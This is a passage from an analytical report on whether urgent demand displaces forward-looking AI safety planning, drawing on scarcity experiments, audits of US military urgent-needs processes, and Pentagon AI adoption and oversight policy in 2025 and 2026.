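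The late group had only ten students, so one more helper would have doubled the 10 percent rate. It is also unclear whether hurry narrowed their attention. Some students apparently did not see the scene as a call for help until later. Others noticed the man but were torn because somebody was waiting for them elsewhere. An analyst who drops a planning task to answer a commander may be torn in the same way, because she knows that the planning matters but the commander is waiting.

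A study by Tomm and Zhao, summarized by the design site Coglode in *Time Scarcity*, looked more directly at what hurried people miss. Ninety people had either 10 or 40 minutes to solve 50 puzzles. Half of the puzzles came with a notice that the question was worth no points and could be skipped. The hurried group missed more of these notices, even though they needed the time more. This looks like tunneling, but the hurried group also had less chance to notice anything, since they had an average of 12 seconds per puzzle and the other group had 48. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a review team too rushed to read about a faster test method will stay slow either way.

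### Does concern about future AI risk crowd out present harms?

Critics of work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival, often argue that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The argument depends on the assumption that total attention to AI risk is roughly fixed. People who fear that present demands crowd out planning often make the same assumption.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that talk of existential risk distracts the public from immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Two experiments used only Americans, and half the participants in the third were British. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential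 risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

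One result favored the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third study, a larger attempt to replicate this, found a small difference in the opposite direction. The three studies tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, so an occasional chance result is to be expected.

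Reading about one kind of AI risk doesn't seem to make people care less about the other, at least during the few minutes of the experiment. But this is a weak test of whether the two compete inside an institution, because participants could rate every risk a ten, while a safety team has to divide limited time among risks. The critics' more serious complaint is about where money, researchers and legislators' time go, and a survey of concern can't settle either that complaint or the opposite one.

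Talk of present harms may even increase interest in AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They give several reasons why warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people, including a reluctance to think about death and a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. That tendency would affect planners as well as voters, since an official who expects AI to improve at a steady pace will overestimate the time left to prepare. However, the researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI. Raising concern also does not necessarily lead anyone to write a plan.

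### From volunteers to institutions

A manager deciding on a safety budget has more reason to think carefully than a volunteer choosing between chocolates, but her personal stake may be just as small. If a plan for the models of 2029 prevents an accident, she will probably have changed jobs by then, and nobody will know which accident the plan prevented.

The volunteers also knew exactly how many chocolates each task would earn them. Five are better than three, so those who took three had clearly made a mistake. Nobody can put a figure like that on the value of a plan for systems that don't exist yet. When a manager puts an urgent request first, we can't tell from her choice alone whether she is making the volunteers' mistake or judging correctly that the request matters more.

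Institutions often make such choices in groups. Suppose a committee of five votes between an urgent job and a more valuable planning job, and each member independently has the same chance of error as the chocolate volunteers. A majority would choose the less valuable job about 2 percent of the time without the false deadline and about 18 percent of the time with it. The committee does better than a single person in both cases, but the deadline multiplies its error rate by nine, compared with little more than two for individuals. Real committees would probably do worse, because members hear the same plea from the same commander and the chair may already have promised him an answer.

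A chain of command also separates the person who sets the deadline from the person who gives up the planning time. In the games, players who borrowed from later rounds bore the loss themselves. A commander who borrows a planner for a month doesn't bear that loss, and so has less reason to hold back than the players had.

The scarcity games offer some support for ring-fencing. In the 2019 blueberry experiment, poor players who could not borrow scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than poor players who could. In the quiz, even interest-free borrowing lowered poor players' scores. A rule that stops an overloaded office from moving its planning staff to urgent work might help it in the same way. But the games included no emergencies in which borrowing would have saved a life. A real rule would need an exception for such emergencies, and people with urgent requests would try to use it.

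These experiments all studied people deciding alone. A closer test would put teams in charge of identical simulated offices, randomly vary the flow of urgent requests, and record how much planning each team did and how much it later lost because of the planning it skipped. The test should also vary who brings up the planning, because in most offices planning for future AI comes up only if it is somebody's job to raise it. The players who bought insurance despite having few shots didn't need anyone to raise it, since the offer was on their screens, with the price and the odds, when they made their choice.

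## Audits and case histories of military urgent-needs processes

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan put the US military under far more pressure than any experiment could, and auditors spent years studying how it coped. Before the wars, the US Army received at most about 20 urgent requests for equipment a year. By 2009 it was receiving about 290 a month but had not added headquarters staff to handle them, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010).

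In US military procurement, an *urgent operational need* is a formal request from a command in or near combat that goes through a faster process than normal requirements. The audits mostly concern bomb detectors, cameras and armored trucks, not AI. But a written request from the field shows what users wanted separately from what leaders ordered, whereas most evidence about AI mixes the two.

### From request to delivery

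A *joint* urgent need affects more than one military service. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) and the 2010 audit describe the steps such a request went through during the two wars:

1. Someone in the field notices a gap, and an officer of at least colonel's rank files a request. It can name a product or only describe the problem.
2. The theater command, such as the US headquarters in Iraq, endorses the request and sends it up to a combatant command, such as US Central Command.
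3. If Central Command agrees, the Joint Staff in Washington *validates* the need, which means confirming that lives or a combat mission will be at risk if nobody meets it.
4. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office created in 2004 to push such requests through, picks a service or agency as sponsor. The sponsor gives the job to a program office or a laboratory.
5. The sponsor finds the money, the program office or laboratory arranges a contract, and the first units receive the equipment.

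The target is two years from validation to first delivery. A 2004 memo set a limit of 120 days for the most pressing needs, but officials found it too hard to meet and informally stretched it to two years. Congress later wrote a range of 2 to 24 months into law.

The process had no steady source of money. A special war fund supplied $443 million for joint needs in fiscal years 2005 to 2008 and nothing in the next two years. A sponsor without spare funds could wait for the next annual budget, move money from another program, or ask the Secretary of Defense to use his *rapid acquisition authority*. This authority let him spend up to $100 million a year, from any available defense funds, on equipment to fix a weakness that had already caused deaths in combat. He could also waive contracting rules that impeded the purchase.

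Urgent requests skip much of the usual paperwork. The normal requirements system took up to 10 months on average just to validate a need. In the 2012 audit, program offices and laboratories awarded contracts without competition for 30 projects, and for 17 they let contractors start work before agreeing on a price. Testing was also shorter. In one case, testers asked for three to four months and got eight weeks. Other checks still applied. One system sat in Afghanistan for three months while officials accredited its network, ground station and aircraft.

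The Pentagon eventually has to decide whether to make the equipment a permanent program, transfer it to a temporary sponsor while the need lasts, or drop it. The counter-bomb agency had to choose within two years, but GAO found in 2011 that Joint Staff policy did not specify who should make this decision or how to track a project before the decision.

### The 2025 reforms

In 2012 the Joint Staff brought joint urgent needs under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Pentagon's general process for deciding what its forces need. On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that the services regained control of setting requirements. A council of their vice chiefs now ranks the main operational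 problems each year, and a new board picks some of them and recommends funding to solve them. The order, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, also calls for earlier work with industry.

Linking problems to money addresses auditors' most frequent complaint about urgent needs. Returning requirements to the services is riskier. According to GAO's *Defense Management* (2011), the Pentagon created JCIDS in 2003 out of concern that a service-dominated system was not meeting the most essential needs of forces in the field. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), one service official welcomed the extra speed but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

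The yearly ranking could help planning for future AI by giving someone a regular occasion to raise the subject, but it could hurt because the vice chiefs who do the ranking must weigh a problem expected in 2029 against this year's problems. They also sit on the Futures Steering Committee, so they at least have a reason to know about future AI.

### Who paid, and how long it took

For the 2010 audit, GAO chose 23 requests for their variety and prominence, so they are not a representative sample. Equipment reached the field within two years of the theater command's endorsement for all but one of them. Funding was the main cause of delay in 11 of them. Communications equipment for troops in Afghanistan took 474 days, including 131 in which officials tried to settle which service would pay. A mobile explosives scanner took 509 days, and the Army spent 293 of them moving the money from other accounts.

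These delays suggest that urgent demand could not easily take money from long-term work. In five years, the Secretary's office used its rapid acquisition authority only four times, for a total of $170 million. Officials told GAO that the services seldom asked for it because it could disrupt the strategy and funding of existing programs. Long-term programs mostly kept their money while soldiers waited. But contractors, budget lines and senior officers protected those programs, and planning for the risks of future AI has little such protection.

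A second audit, GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011), counted at least 31 organizations involved in meeting urgent needs and put the cost of those needs at $76.9 billion or more over six fiscal years. No single senior official was in charge. The Army and the Marine Corps were each developing rollers to set off mines in front of vehicles. The Marine version cost about $85,000 apiece, and the Army's cost $77,000 to $225,000. Officials disagreed about which worked better, and nobody had tested them side by side.

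The 2012 audit has the strongest design of the three. GAO sampled 28 of the 70 joint needs validated between April 2008 and December 2010: all 14 that cost over $100 million and a random 14 of the rest. It later dropped three. The remaining 25 needs had led to 45 projects, 30 of which had usable dates up to delivery. Of those 30, 26 had met the two-year target or were expected to.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because seven of the 26 had not delivered anything yet, and 19 of the 30 were behind schedule. The measured time also began only at validation. In 13 of the cases in the 2010 audit, the theater command's endorsement came 6 to 446 days after the request was written. Requests that stalled before validation could not enter the 2012 sample.

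The audit also found that buying a finished product took longer than developing a new one:

| Median months after validation | Off-the-shelf product | Modified product | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available | 6.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contract awarded | 9.5 | 4 | 2 |
| First delivery | 13.5 | 12 | 11 |

Finished products did arrive faster once there was a contract. All 13 projects of the other two kinds built on work already under way when the sponsor assigned the job. One team was weeks from delivering its first surveillance sensors to another customer when the Joint Staff validated the need. For another request, a contractor had already designed a tow truck because it expected the new armored vehicles to need one. The truck reached the field within six months.

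Only four of the delivered projects used new technology, and three of those answered the same request. This small sample still suggests that work done in advance can help people who make urgent requests, if someone correctly guessed what they would need. The equivalent for AI would be having tests for autonomous models ready before a commander asks to use such a model.

### Testing, training and upkeep

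The Pentagon knew much less about what happened after delivery. *Fulfillment of Urgent Operational Needs* (2009), a report by a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers, concluded that the department had responded to many urgent needs by developing and shipping equipment without any testing or training, a practice it called "drive-by fieldings". Some of the equipment ended up in warehouses because nobody had arranged spare parts or taught the troops to use it.

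The task force could not say how common this was because the services supplied very few of the records it asked for. The Marine Corps had received more than 480 urgent requests since 2001 but supplied data on 16. The task force also listed organizations with good practices in various parts of the process, but found none for deciding whether to keep or drop equipment.

The aerial surveillance system Angel Fire shows what can happen without such checks. Troops had asked for surveillance around the clock, but Angel Fire worked only in daylight. It still stayed in the field for more than 18 months, until the command that had requested it withdrew the request in December 2008. Joint officials told GAO that the service responsible had not tracked how well it worked.

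In 2007, the Joint Staff had tried to fix this kind of problem by proposing a formal system for reporting whether equipment met the need. The combatant commands objected that their resources were committed to planning and managing operations, and that providing feedback was the services' job. The services thought the users should provide it. The proposal failed partly because of this disagreement.

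This is the closest thing in the audits to displacement. The Joint Staff proposed a specific piece of oversight, and the commands it would have burdened turned it down, saying they were busy with a war. But the proposal was for a check on present systems, and the commands may have used the war as an excuse in a dispute over whose job the check was. The Joint Staff also tried again in 2008, so the war at most delayed the idea.

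Britain paid for its *urgent operational requirements* largely from a Treasury reserve outside the normal defense budget, which spared its forces some of the American arguments over money. The National Audit Office reported in 2009 that troops training at home were short of the new equipment because most of it had gone to the front. As a result, the soldiers who most needed practice with it often first used it in a war zone.

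### The case for two separate paths

The Defense Science Board task force thought one system could not handle both urgent requests and major weapons. A normal program aims for a 99 percent solution and takes years, while an urgent one should accept 75 percent or less and deliver within 24 months. Testing would also serve a different purpose for urgent items. Testers would report what an item could and could not do, and commanders would decide whether that was good enough.

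The task force proposed a new agency for urgent needs, with its own fund of about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, or roughly $3 billion a year. The money would not expire or depend on a war. The task force wanted the agency to be separate partly because the existing procurement workforce was rewarded for following complex rules precisely and got into trouble for bypassing them, so it would always treat speed as a threat. It also argued that organizations that had succeeded with unfamiliar work had usually set up a separate unit for it, as IBM did when it split its personal computer division from mainframes.

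This is an argument for ring-fencing urgent work to protect it from the long-term bureaucracy. The same reasoning could also support a protected group for future AI risks, because that work doesn't fit the main organization's habits either. But commanders ask an urgent-needs agency for its products every week, while a separate planning group could end up as isolated as Simon feared.

The task force also wanted someone to sort requests as they arrived. About 6,400 of the Army's 6,700 urgent requests were for standard equipment the Army already owned, such as rifles for artillerymen doing infantry work. If a similar share applied to the 290 requests a month in 2009, only about 13 a month needed something new. The office was mostly redistributing stock rather than finding new equipment, so a separate queue for supplies might have freed much of its time.

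The Joint Staff rejected only five of the 288 joint requests submitted between 2005 and May 2009, three of them because they asked for troops. Commanders may have filtered out the worst ideas beforehand, but so few rejections suggest that the system controlled demand mainly through delay, which affects good and bad requests alike.

The Pentagon did not create the agency, but in 2011 it gave a committee of senior officials, the Senior Integration Group, authority to set priorities among joint urgent needs and resolve disputes about them.

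### The mine-resistant vehicle

Critics who say that militaries neglect present users for imagined futures have a strong example in the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP. The MRAP is a heavy truck whose V-shaped hull deflects blasts from below. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq filed an urgent request for 1,169 of them because roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of an explosion.

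The request never reached the Marine council that could have approved it. The Pentagon's inspector general found in December 2008 that officials at the Marine Corps' development command had stopped processing it in August 2005, without developing a plan or seeking funding. The Marine Corps had decided to rely on Humvees with more armor, which it could get sooner.

Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, finished a study of the delay in January 2008. He concluded that hundreds of deaths and injuries could have been prevented if mass purchases had begun in 2005. In his account, officials saw the MRAP as competing for money they wanted for future vehicles, including a lighter truck that would not be ready until about 2012. The Marine Corps said the study represented his own views, and it defended the armored Humvee as the best vehicle available at the time.

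The Marine Corps had passed over an existing vehicle partly to protect two future ones. The light truck began to reach Army units only in 2019, 14 years after that decision, and the Pentagon canceled the Marines' planned amphibious vehicle in 2011.

Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, made the MRAP the Pentagon's top procurement priority in May 2007. The department bought about 27,000 MRAPs for between $40 billion and $50 billion. Gates later wrote that most officials had thought the war would end soon and had expected the vehicles to be surplus afterward. They were partly right, since the services gave away or scrapped much of the fleet, but only after the vehicles had been used in years of fighting.

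The number of lives MRAPs saved is disputed. Pentagon officials gave estimates as high as 40,000, about six times the number of Americans who died in Iraq and Afghanistan. That figure is plausible only if nearly everyone in an MRAP that hit a bomb would have died in another vehicle. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units before and after they changed vehicles. They found that replacing unarmored vehicles with moderately armored ones had saved many lives, but they found no further gain from MRAPs, which cost about three times as much as moderately armored vehicles.

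Defenders replied that troops were much more likely to survive a bomb in an MRAP than in a Humvee. Both findings could be true, because insurgents could respond with larger bombs and commanders could send the stronger vehicles down more dangerous roads. A unit's losses might then stay the same even though each blast killed fewer people. Violence in Iraq was also falling when most of the vehicles arrived, so simple comparisons overstate the MRAP's benefit. The economists' result weakens the case for buying 27,000 MRAPs, but it doesn't excuse the handling of the request for the first 1,169, which nobody ever properly evaluated.

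The inspector general's other main finding was that the Pentagon had known about the threat from mines, and about vehicles that resisted them, for years before the invasion of Iraq, but had not written a requirement for such vehicles or bought any. South Africa had developed the V-shaped hull decades earlier. This complicates the critics' lesson, because the Marines suffered not only from officials protecting plans for the next generation of vehicles, but also from their predecessors' failure to plan for a danger they knew about. The earlier failure is much closer to what forward-looking safety planning is meant to prevent.

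Britain had similar trouble even with separate funding. The official Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that the Ministry of Defence had been slow to respond to roadside bombs, and that the delays in supplying better-protected patrol vehicles should not have been tolerated. The Treasury could pay for a requirement quickly only after somebody had written it, and it was unclear who in the ministry was responsible for identifying gaps in equipment.

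### "Next-war-itis" and the reply

In a May 2008 speech, Gates generalized from cases like this and complained of "next-war-itis", the defense establishment's tendency to favor what a future conflict might require over what troops needed now. That September he explained that he objected to a preoccupation with future conventional wars that left too little for the kind of war the country was fighting. He said it would be irresponsible not to prepare for the future.

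Some figures supported him. By his rough estimate in April 2009, about 10 percent of the defense budget he was proposing went to irregular warfare, 50 percent to conventional threats and 40 percent to equipment useful for both. But this split is a poor guide to total spending, because Congress paid for much of the cost of Iraq and Afghanistan through separate war funding. The Defense Science Board task force found that more than 70 percent of the money for joint urgent needs had gone to two programs, MRAPs and the agency that fought roadside bombs.

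Other officers thought the current wars were crowding out preparation for other conflicts. General George Casey, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress in February 2008 that the Army was "out of balance". Demand for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan exceeded what it could sustain and left too few forces ready for anything else. Units had about a year at home between deployments and spent most of it preparing for the next one. That year, three colonels who had commanded brigades warned that the field artillery was losing its ability to support a conventional battle because so many of its soldiers were guarding convoys or patrolling on foot.

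The artillery case meets the test for displacement better than most. The Army had a regular gunnery training program, and units skipped it because commanders needed the same soldiers for other work. The colonels were defending a specialty they cared about, but GAO independently noted that artillery units were deploying as infantry, with fewer howitzers and more armored vehicles.

Gates and his critics could both be right because they were describing different resources. Money for future weapons was well protected by law, contracts and the services' own interests, but a commander could redirect soldiers' time within days. If AI institutions work the same way, a protected budget for future risks may survive a surge in demand while the staff it was meant to fund are working on something else.

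### Palantir and the Army's own software

An early dispute about software followed a similar course to the MRAP case. The Army was building a large intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System, to connect its many sources of data. In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior US intelligence officer in Afghanistan, filed a joint urgent need saying that analysts lacked the tools to make sense of their information. He did not name a product, but several Army units soon asked for Palantir, then a young company, whose software Marines and special operations troops were already using.

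Army headquarters resisted, and its officials said that Palantir did less than the official system and did not share data well with other software. They also worried about depending on a company that controlled its own technology. Users replied that the official system was slow, hard to learn and prone to crashing. Army testers reported in April 2012 that soldiers liked Palantir, but the Army withdrew their report and issued another that omitted the recommendation to supply more of the software.

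The office that ran the official system also had trouble delivering quickly. The 2012 audit includes a joint urgent need for software to give analysts access to data held in different intelligence networks. The office took 28 months to deliver the software, including 21 months after it awarded the contract. Its officials said they had spent much of that time explaining the software to the agency that ran the network and working out how to share data. The delay does not prove that Palantir would have been faster, because Palantir might have faced the same obstacles.

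Palantir sued in 2016, and a federal judge ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law by failing to properly consider whether a commercial product could meet its needs. An appeals court agreed in 2018. The Army chose Palantir to supply part of the system in 2019, long after most of the troops who had asked for its software in Afghanistan had gone home.

The users had judged the software more accurately than headquarters had, but headquarters' worry about dependence was also reasonable, and more forward-looking. By 2026 Central Command was using Claude through a Palantir system, so one company's software had brought a much more powerful technology into a war. An analyst in 2010 had no reason to think about that, though somebody at headquarters did. However, the Army used its concern about the future to defend its own product, when it could have bought Palantir on terms that kept the Army's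 data portable.

### The hours nobody audited

Attention from senior officials made urgent requests move much faster. The median time from validation to funding fell from eight months for needs validated in 2008 to one month for those validated in 2010, even though a troop surge in Afghanistan had increased demand. Pentagon officials credited a group of senior leaders that met every three weeks, the forerunner of the Senior Integration Group.

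That comes to about 17 meetings a year for some of the busiest people in the department. GAO examined how quickly urgent equipment arrived and what had helped, and by those measures the group succeeded. GAO did not examine what the group's members would otherwise have done with the time. They may have skipped unimportant meetings, or they may have put off work on threats that were still ten years away.

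Auditors leave out missing plans because they compare what an agency did with a written standard, such as a two-year target or a record-keeping rule. If no rule requires a plan, they have no standard to apply and no file to inspect. The inspector general could report the Pentagon's failure to prepare for mines only because the threat was already well documented and the war had shown the harm caused by the neglect.

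Auditors could compare, month by month, the vice chiefs' attendance at the Futures Steering Committee's quarterly meetings with their attendance at meetings on current operational problems. If the vice chiefs sent deputies to the committee whenever requests from the field surged, and returned when requests fell, that would be better evidence that urgent demand displaces planning than anything in the audits of Iraq and Afghanistan.

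## The record of military AI adoption in 2025 and 2026

In Iraq and Afghanistan, forces in the field sent urgent requests to a slow bureaucracy. For AI, much of the urgency in 2025 and 2026 came instead from the Pentagon's leaders, who told the bureaucracy to act as though it were already at war. Demand from the field also rose when the United States went to war in late February 2026.

### How urgency became policy

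The central document is the six-page AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 as a memo from Hegseth. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from the chatbot service GenAI.mil to AI agents for battle management. Each has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three follow-on projects. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs AI policy for the whole department, ranks these by speed and impact.

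The monthly reports on the seven projects must focus on how fast the projects deploy AI and how long each work cycle takes. The memo's public text includes no monthly measure of safety or reliability.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. If testers need three months to examine a model, they have to start two months before its release. That requires early access from the developer and tests that already exist. Without both, either troops will start using the model before the tests finish, or somebody will shorten the tests.

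A new monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring rules, security approvals for connecting software to military networks, and testing. In remarks carried by Air University, he said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board cannot waive the assessments of AI models or the Futures Steering Committee, because Congress wrote both into law. Much of the Pentagon's other AI safety policy is not required by statute, so the board could waive it.

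Under the clause that may matter most for planning, decisions about future funding for AI tools are to depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help the mission. But a plan for supervising the models of 2029 has no users to count. Hegseth also ordered a budget review of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which gives even commanders with no interest in AI a reason to request it.

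Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a term he did not define. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, but in a Pentagon memo it could mean agreement among offices. Hegseth may have been accepting less reliable control over AI in order to move faster, or he may only have been telling officials to stop waiting for one another.

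President Trump followed on June 5 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11's aim as speeding up the use of advanced AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for the best commercial models to reach national security staff "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures accordingly.

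But NSPM-11 contains more about safety than the January strategy. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllable as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must prioritize research on making AI controllable and review their AI policies every year because capabilities keep changing. Those two duties come close to forward-looking safety planning. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods, with drafts due by October 3, 2026, almost nine months after the 30-day rule for new models was introduced. A proposed test range for national security AI depends on funding from Congress.

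### The waiver for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The current version, from January 2023, was the first major update since 2012, according to DefenseScoop (2023). It created a working group to help senior officials review proposed weapons. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as human-supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

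The Deputy Secretary's urgent-need waiver covers the senior review but not the separate legal review. Under the older urgent-needs process, the Joint Staff first had to confirm that lives or a combat mission were at risk. For the waiver, the Deputy Secretary judges the urgency, and since January has also received monthly reports on the speed of the pace-setting projects.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, which made the new version due on September 3, 2026. The update had not appeared by late July, when Tan (2026) argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to a debate over whether the guardrails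 on military AI are adequate.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hurried rewrite. He asked what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The previous revision came after ten years, so 90 days looks short. An annual review still suits AI better than a ten-year gap, provided that reviewers have time to do it properly.

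The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the next defense policy act would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene or shut them down, a manual fail-safe, and records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the text comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it.

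The Barrier Removal Board would have no authority over a review required by statute. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could give planners the incident records they usually lack. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

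### Demand from the field and orders from above

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth's strategy was issued. According to reported figures, US forces using Maven struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, and classified use rose by 89 percent in a month.

The target count alone is weak evidence of demand, because planners without Maven would have struck many of the same places, perhaps more slowly. The rise in use is better evidence. The strategy memo, already several weeks old, may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to be why use almost doubled in a month of fighting. Overworked analysts and targeting staff used the tool more because it saved them time.

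That demand ran into a shortage of computing power. In January, Hegseth had already promised "substantial resources" for more of it, and NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to plan for adequate access. An operational query and a test of next year's model may need the same classified chips. If operations use 40 percent of a computing cluster, an 89 percent rise brings them to 76 percent, which leaves some room for tests. If they start at 60 percent, the same rise exceeds the cluster's capacity, and tests will probably be delayed first. Confirming whether that happened in 2026 would require the scheduling logs.

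GenAI.mil, by contrast, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief said, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). That is about 43 percent of the department's roughly 3.5 million people, or half if the total is three million civilian and military personnel, the figure Hegseth gave in the January strategy.

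This is fast growth for new office software. But GenAI.mil was one of Hegseth's seven projects, and he had ordered the department to measure its use. Anyone who badly wanted a chatbot had access to one in December, yet after six months of official encouragement more than half the workforce still hadn't tried it. Those who had tried it often used generative AI for paperwork such as personnel evaluations, award citations and counseling statements. People plainly like having a tool for this, but few would call the need urgent.

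### The Responsible AI program

GAO's report of October 14, 2026 (GAO-27-107837) is the most detailed public account of how AI oversight changed in these years. CDAO officials told GAO that the division running Responsible AI was also responsible for streamlining rules, so its role was never only to restrain the use of AI. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO from directly under the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has also been in charge of the Barrier Removal Board since January 2026.

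The Responsible AI Working Council, the program's main forum, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 while officials worked on other priorities, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials in four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that working together would have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the program, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure.

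The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets, so it broke no rule by not meeting. GAO warned that it could lapse again.

GAO reported that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The posts date from a 2023 memo and include one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill more while a reorganization continued.

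In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan were still incomplete. The department had finished 35 in about four years, and at that pace the rest would take until 2029. Lines of effort vary in size, though, and officials may have left the hardest until last. One of the first they completed was naming Responsible AI leads in each part of the department, which is easier than building a working test.

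GAO also surveyed ten components of the department, including the five armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, between June 12 and August 14, 2025. Each answered questions about one use of AI, with the results that EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports:

| Question about the chosen system | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
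| Had they set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | 9 had |
| Had they taken steps toward oversight activities? | 7 had |
| Had their office identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Would anyone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

GAO cautioned that the results do not generalize. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher, so the survey covers fewer than 3 percent of them. The components picked their own examples and may have chosen ones they were proud of. If so, it is more worrying that three of them did not know about monitoring. The survey ended before the January strategy and the war, so it predates the military's hardest push for speed.

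More staff at headquarters would not remove two of the obstacles the services described in their written answers. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much of the wartime use took place. The Air Force said that it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. The Pentagon agreed by email with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. GAO has set no date for either.

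### The independent test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts, and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the details and draws on a separate GAO review. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal and ready.

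The cut removes 76 percent of the authorized civilian posts. Defense News earlier put it at more than half of the office; the figures probably differ because of vacancies and military staff. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a temporary funding law paused layoffs across the government in November. Staffing has since partly recovered, but the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for the next fiscal year. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

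The office has limited coverage of the rapid programs through which AI often reaches troops. Federal law requires it to report on major weapons before full production, so a smaller staff will probably do those reports first and may never get to new software that a unit adopts in a month. In January Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", which limits the restrictions that developers can place on their models. The government's own testers now have to supply whatever protection those restrictions gave, with a smaller staff.

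### Planning for more advanced AI

Congress required the Department of Defense to establish the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. It is the only body in this record whose main job is to plan for AI that does not exist yet. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) called its members "top brass".

Lawfare summarizes their duties as forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' progress, studying threats, writing policies to reduce risk, and planning for systems such as artificial general intelligence.

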